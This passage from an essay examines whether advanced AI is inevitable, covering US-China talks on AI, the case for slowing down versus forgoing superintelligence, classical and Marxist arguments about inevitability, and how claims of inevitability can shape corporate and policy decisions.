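An American law would not stop a Chinese company from training a stronger model in China. After a summit in September, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

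The American treasury secretary also said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an inspector can't tell from the outside whether an officer made a decision or merely approved the AI's.

None of this yet restricts how strong an AI either country may build. The incident channel could still help, because if each side learns about the other's serious accidents, their estimates of the danger should move closer together, and an agreement is much easier when both estimates are above the threshold. Governments took decades to build the treaty and inspections that limit nuclear weapons, even though uranium enrichment, unlike AI development, was not getting six times easier every year.

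Amodei wants a safety agreement with China and also wants to keep it short of advanced chips, and these aims are in tension. Chip restrictions may preserve the American lead, which would give American companies more room to slow down. But they also give China less reason to trust American motives, and a country that is behind may see a limit on further progress as a way to keep it behind.

### Slowing down and forgoing

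Most of the proposals from 2026 are about delaying stronger AI rather than never building it. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose great benefits. Borretti wants people to forgo superintelligence, and thinks there may be no safe way to build it.

An agreement to slow down is easier to keep than one to forgo stronger AI, because its members give up less. Suppose that forgoing stronger AI is worth 2 to each developer and involves no risk, and that the chance of catastrophe in a race is 20%. A developer that breaks the agreement can expect 10 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.2 = 2, the same as if it keeps its word. Now suppose that slowing down is worth 8 if all goes well and halves the chance of catastrophe to 10%. Each developer can then expect 8 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 4.2, which is better than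 either cheating or forgoing.

The advantage disappears if slowing down does little for safety. If it reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 20% to 18%, each developer's expected payoff is about 1.2, less than it would get by forgoing the technology or by cheating. Häggström raises this kind of objection to a 14-day wait. Extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer, and a short delay may not be enough.

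A conditional slowdown can also become permanent. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would stay below a limit until they reached a particular milestone in understanding their models. If they never reached it, they would never cross the limit. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, seem to accept this. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

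Amodei likewise writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means it, building stronger AI is avoidable for Anthropic, since the decision depends on what its leaders believe. But if Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would still have their own models, staff and chips, and would probably continue unless they came to share its belief or a government stopped them.

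## What follows if a technology really is unavoidable

Even a correct forecast that others will build a technology does not show, on its own, that stopping would be pointless or that a developer is free to carry on. This would apply to Anthropic's leaders, for example, if they came to believe that nobody could build stronger AI safely but were sure that their rivals would build it anyway.

### The idle argument

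Ancient philosophers knew a general version of this reasoning as the *idle argument*. Cicero gives the example of a sick person in *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, a doctor can't save you, so there is no point in calling one. Anyone who accepted this argument would do nothing all their life.

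The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He thought some events, such as the death of Socrates on a certain day, could be fated whatever anyone did, while others depended on something else happening too. Laius, for example, cannot father Oedipus without sleeping with his wife. In the same way, a patient's recovery and the visit to the doctor that brings it about may both be fated. Chrysippus called such events "confatal".

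His reply doesn't depend on fate. Suppose nine in ten patients with a disease see a doctor, and 95% of those patients recover, compared with 45% of those who don't see one. The overall recovery rate is 90%, but a patient who hears that figure and stays home because of it lowers her chance of recovery from 95% to 45%. A forecast that engineers will soon build some machine usually includes a similar assumption, that many engineers will keep working on it.

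Chrysippus's reply helps people who want to prevent a technology less. If its adoption is unavoidable in the strong sense, it will happen even if a particular engineer refuses to work on the technology. For her, adoption is more like the death of Socrates, and the idle argument is right that she can't prevent it. But she still has a reason to act if she can affect when the technology arrives, which version people use or who gets hurt, just as a patient who is certain to die has a reason to call a doctor who can relieve the pain.

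### Why work for an inevitable revolution?

Marxists have faced the same puzzle. The socialist writer John Molyneux asks why anyone needs to fight for socialism if Marx proved that it was inevitable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen addressed the puzzle in a footnote to his book on Marx's theory of history, quoted in Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022). If the revolution is inevitable, he wrote, that is "because of what men, being rational, are bound to do". His point is that the revolution will come through people's actions. A critic in Left Voice calls this fatalism, but fatalism is the view that the revolution will come whatever people do.

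Cohen's answer requires that joining the revolution is rational. Bertram and Carling (2016), in *Zabrnięcie w rewolucję* ("Stumbling into Revolution"), discuss the objection that a self-interested worker would leave the fighting to others. Suppose the revolution would be worth 100 to each of a million workers. Joining leaves a worker worse off by 1 and raises the chance of success by one in a million, so her own expected gain from that higher chance is only 0.0001. If all the workers think only of themselves, they all stay at home. But her joining is worth 100 to the workers as a whole, so she would join if she cared about each of the others slightly more than 1% as much as she cares about herself.

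New technology seldom has this problem, because a company that buys a cheaper machine keeps the savings. Opponents of the technology, however, are tempted to leave the work to others, because someone who refuses the machine bears all the disadvantages of refusing, while any benefit goes to everybody. Barnett and colleagues' prediction that companies will replace their workers with AI is a claim of Cohen's kind, but it is more plausible than Cohen's because each company has a selfish reason to do its part.

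### Berlin on responsibility

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried more about what belief in inevitability does to responsibility. In *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture published in 1954, he argued that if laws of history determine what people do, nobody could have acted differently, so it makes no sense to praise or blame them. Cicero reports a similar argument from the philosopher Carneades: if everything followed from a chain of earlier causes, nothing would be in our power, but some things plainly are.

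Berlin also accused people of using inevitability as a "moral alibi" to shift responsibility for their actions onto vast impersonal forces. He quoted the American judge Louis Brandeis, who said that "the irresistible is often only that which is not resisted".

The Marxist writer Isaac Deutscher (1955), in *Determinists All*, agreed with Berlin that determinism can serve as an alibi, and said the old German Social Democrats had often used it to excuse their passivity. But he thought Berlin had confused determinism with fatalism. The communists of the 1950s were determinists, and they were clearly not passive. He added that a theory isn't false just because people misuse it as an excuse, which seems right.

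Philosophers still dispute whether determinism would rule out responsibility. Chrysippus thought it would not. A push starts a cylinder moving, but it rolls because of its own shape. He argued that outside events prompt us in much the same way, while our own character determines how we respond.

We don't have to settle this to judge the people who build an unavoidable technology. Even if it would be adopted whoever was deciding, each person can still decide what to do. A Japanese lord who bought guns in the sixteenth century chose to buy them, and his neighbours could reasonably ask him why.

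### "If we don't, someone else will"

A developer's choice to build a technology can matter even if a rival would otherwise build the same thing. If the rival would finish eight months later, going first makes the technology arrive eight months sooner. The developer may also make and govern it differently from the rival, with lasting effects.

Either part can be larger. Suppose the rival's version would do 10 units of net harm a month and the developer's safer version would do 9. The rival's version would arrive eight months later, so over the next ten years it would do 112 × 10 = 1,120 units of harm, while the developer's would do 120 × 9 = 1,080. Going first would therefore prevent 40 units of harm, but it would increase total harm if the developer's version were less than about 7% safer.

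This calculation assumes that the safer version keeps the rival's off the market. If the rival arrives on time and takes half the users, the total harm is 8 × 9 + 112 × 9.5 = 1,136, which is worse than if the developer had done nothing. The calculation also assumes that the rival is certain to succeed. If the chance is only 95%, the expected harm from leaving the technology to the rival is 1,064, so staying out is again less harmful, even if the developer's version would have won every customer. Building something harmful in order to build it more safely can be justified only if it is almost certain that someone else would build it otherwise.

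Going first has little effect when a rival would soon make much the same product and having it eight months earlier does little good or harm. A new accounting program is probably like this. But if a vaccine prevents 10,000 deaths a month, having it eight months earlier saves 80,000 lives. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. An eight-month delay would have moved the test to March 1946, and the war might have ended before then without the bomb.

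The eight-month gap may also depend on the developer. Bell worked faster once he heard about Gray's experiments, and a rival AI company may be only eight months behind because it is trying to catch up. If the rival would take fourteen months without a competitor ahead of it, the developer's continued work brings the technology forward by fourteen months rather than eight.

Suppose that two companies are ready to release the same product on the same day, and that a third is three years behind. Each of the two can truthfully say that refusing alone would change nothing, but if both refuse, they delay the product by three years. A company should therefore count its effect as zero when deciding whether to drop out by itself, but as a three-year delay when deciding whether to propose an agreement to the other.

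A small effect doesn't remove blame. If it did, two companies that together caused an early release would each escape responsibility for it. A thief who steals an unlocked bicycle an hour before another thief would have taken it deprives the owner of only an hour's use, but he still has to return the bicycle. Few inventors would accept the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it also takes away credit. If Bell deserves no blame for any harm the telephone did, because Gray would have invented it, he deserves no praise for it either.

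A developer can have a good defence if its version is safer and displaces a worse one. But that defence rests on the product's safety, which other people can check, and inevitability is only one of its premises.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum went further, arguing that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself. L. M. Sacasas quotes the passage in The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage*. On Weizenbaum's view, an engineer can be right to refuse even if someone else quickly replaces her. People who judge acts only by their results will disagree, but they too can criticise the two companies for what they did together.

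### Forecasts and recommendations

The longer a technology would otherwise take to arrive, the greater the effect of building it now. A developer whose nearest rival is eighty years behind brings the technology forward 120 times as far as one whose nearest rival is eight months behind. This is why Borretti objects to arguing from "it will be built eventually" to "we may as well build it now". He adds that we can't control what the world will be like in a million years, but have some control over what people build today.

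A forecast also differs from a recommendation. In *Doesn't framing the disruption as inevitable shut down debate* (2026), RethinkX, a group that forecasts the effects of new technology, says it considers the replacement of human labour by AI and robots effectively unstoppable, because they will be much cheaper and companies in many countries are developing them at once. But it says this is not a judgement about what ought to happen, and that people can still choose how to share the gains and which uses to ban. The distinction is sound, since someone can forecast a flood without wanting one, and the forecast is a good reason to build a wall.

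RethinkX also wants to move the debate away from whether the technology will arrive, which it regards as "effectively settled". That is riskier, because even a small chance of preventing a technology can be worth pursuing. Suppose preventing it would be worth 100, preparing for it would be worth 20, and a campaigner has time for only one. If she thinks her efforts have a 3% chance of preventing it, she should prepare. But if preparation would help so little that it is worth only 2, she should try to prevent it. She will miss this if she has already rounded 3% down to zero. Borretti similarly complains that many AI safety researchers are so sure superintelligence is coming that they look only for ways to make it go well, and never ask what to do if there are none.

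RethinkX's own examples leave more room for refusing a technology than it suggests. Under one of them, the Montreal Protocol treaty, countries have phased out 98% of the substances that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs. The countries largely gave up the technology itself, although RethinkX treats this as a case of governing a technology's harms. They were able to give it up partly because industry developed substitutes.

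The other example is Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which limited self-propelled vehicles to 2 miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. According to RethinkX, the law held back the British car industry for about 31 years while France and Germany moved ahead. But the first petrol cars appeared in the 1880s, so for much of that time there was no petrol car industry to hold back. The example supports the claim that a country that abstains gives its rivals an advantage, though Britain was still one of the richest countries in the world when it dropped the rules.

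### How the claim can help make itself true

Telling people that a technology is inevitable can make its adoption more likely. Suppose a project needs money from 60 out of 100 investors, and each will invest only if she expects enough of the others to do so. All of them will invest if they expect the project to go ahead, and none will if they expect it to fail, so either forecast would come true. One confident speech might determine which forecast they believe. Opponents also depend on what people expect. A campaign that needs 1,000 volunteers will fail if half of them stay at home because they have heard that it is hopeless.

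Claiming that a technology is inevitable can also persuade rivals that they are in a race. In the game between two AI developers with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the claim might lower each developer's confidence that the other will hold back from 60% to 40%, below the 50% each needs to hold back itself. Both would then race, even though the technology and its dangers had not changed.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this pressure in the history of ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across many kinds of task. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that technology was bound to reach a "singularity", a point of runaway change. Ten years later he added a reason based on human nature: superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build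 them first. Fisher and Severini think that anyone who believes this has a strong motive to join the race. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

This is plausible, but Fisher and Severini study arguments and do not measure how much the belief has changed anyone's decisions. Companies would compete to build AGI for the money even if nobody had called it inevitable. A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Scientists' warnings about the ozone layer helped produce the treaty that kept the worst of those warnings from coming true.

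If a technology arrives only because people expected it to, it wasn't unavoidable in the strong sense, unless nothing realistic could have changed their minds. The investors who all funded the project could just as easily have all declined.

Claiming that a technology is inevitable can also help managers win arguments inside a company. Leonardi and Jackson (2004), in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, studied the mergers of the regional telephone company US West with the newer Qwest, and of AOL with Time Warner. They found that leaders publicly justified the mergers by saying technology had made them inevitable, which left little room for other explanations. At Qwest, the same story helped justify the dominance of Qwest's culture over US West's.

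In *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, Leonardi (2008) argues more generally that how a new technology will fit an organisation's culture is an open question. Talk of inevitability makes it look settled, he says, often to the advantage of people who are already powerful. The paper is theoretical, and we can't tell from the two mergers whether either deal would have failed without the story of inevitability. But AOL and Time Warner separated in 2009, so technology evidently did not require them to be one company.

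### Who gains from the claim

People who sell a technology benefit when others think it is inevitable. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) points out that AI companies have an "obvious interest" in this belief, since they make money when people adopt AI. He also worries that governments that accept it will put their effort into an arms race and overlook the chance to work with their adversaries to limit military AI.

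A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence for it, but doesn't make the claim false. An umbrella seller who says it will rain may be right, but would probably have said so anyway. Suppose you think a claim of inevitability is 50% likely to be true, and that a company would make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. Hearing the company make it should raise your estimate only to about 51%. Hearing it from a more impartial speaker, who would make it 95% of the time if it were true but only 20% of the time if it were false, should raise your estimate to about 83%. You learn almost nothing from the company's claim, so you have to look at costs, competitors and the other conditions yourself.

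Sacasas finds it odd that some people who call AI inevitable also use their money and power to make sure everyone adopts it. He calls this "manufactured inevitability". His examples include Ohio State University making AI use compulsory, Purdue University requiring competence in AI for graduation, and software updates that add AI features nobody asked for.

An AI company can be sure that people will adopt AI and still spend heavily so that they adopt its product, just as a brewer advertises its own beer to people who would drink beer anyway. A university may require AI skills because it expects its students to need them. But Sacasas is right to distrust the resulting usage figures. If students use AI because they can't graduate otherwise, their use is poor evidence that they would have chosen it, and it doesn't prove that AI was bound to spread.

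Eisikovits cites smartphones as a technology people changed their minds about. For years Americans treated phones and social media as a fact of life. Then evidence emerged that they were harming teenagers' mental health, and school districts across the country started to ban phones. A pupil who gives up her phone alone may lose touch with her friends, but a school can ban phones for everyone at once. The bans are good evidence that people can remove a widely used technology from a particular place, but not that they can do without it altogether, since most of those pupils switch their phones back on when they leave.
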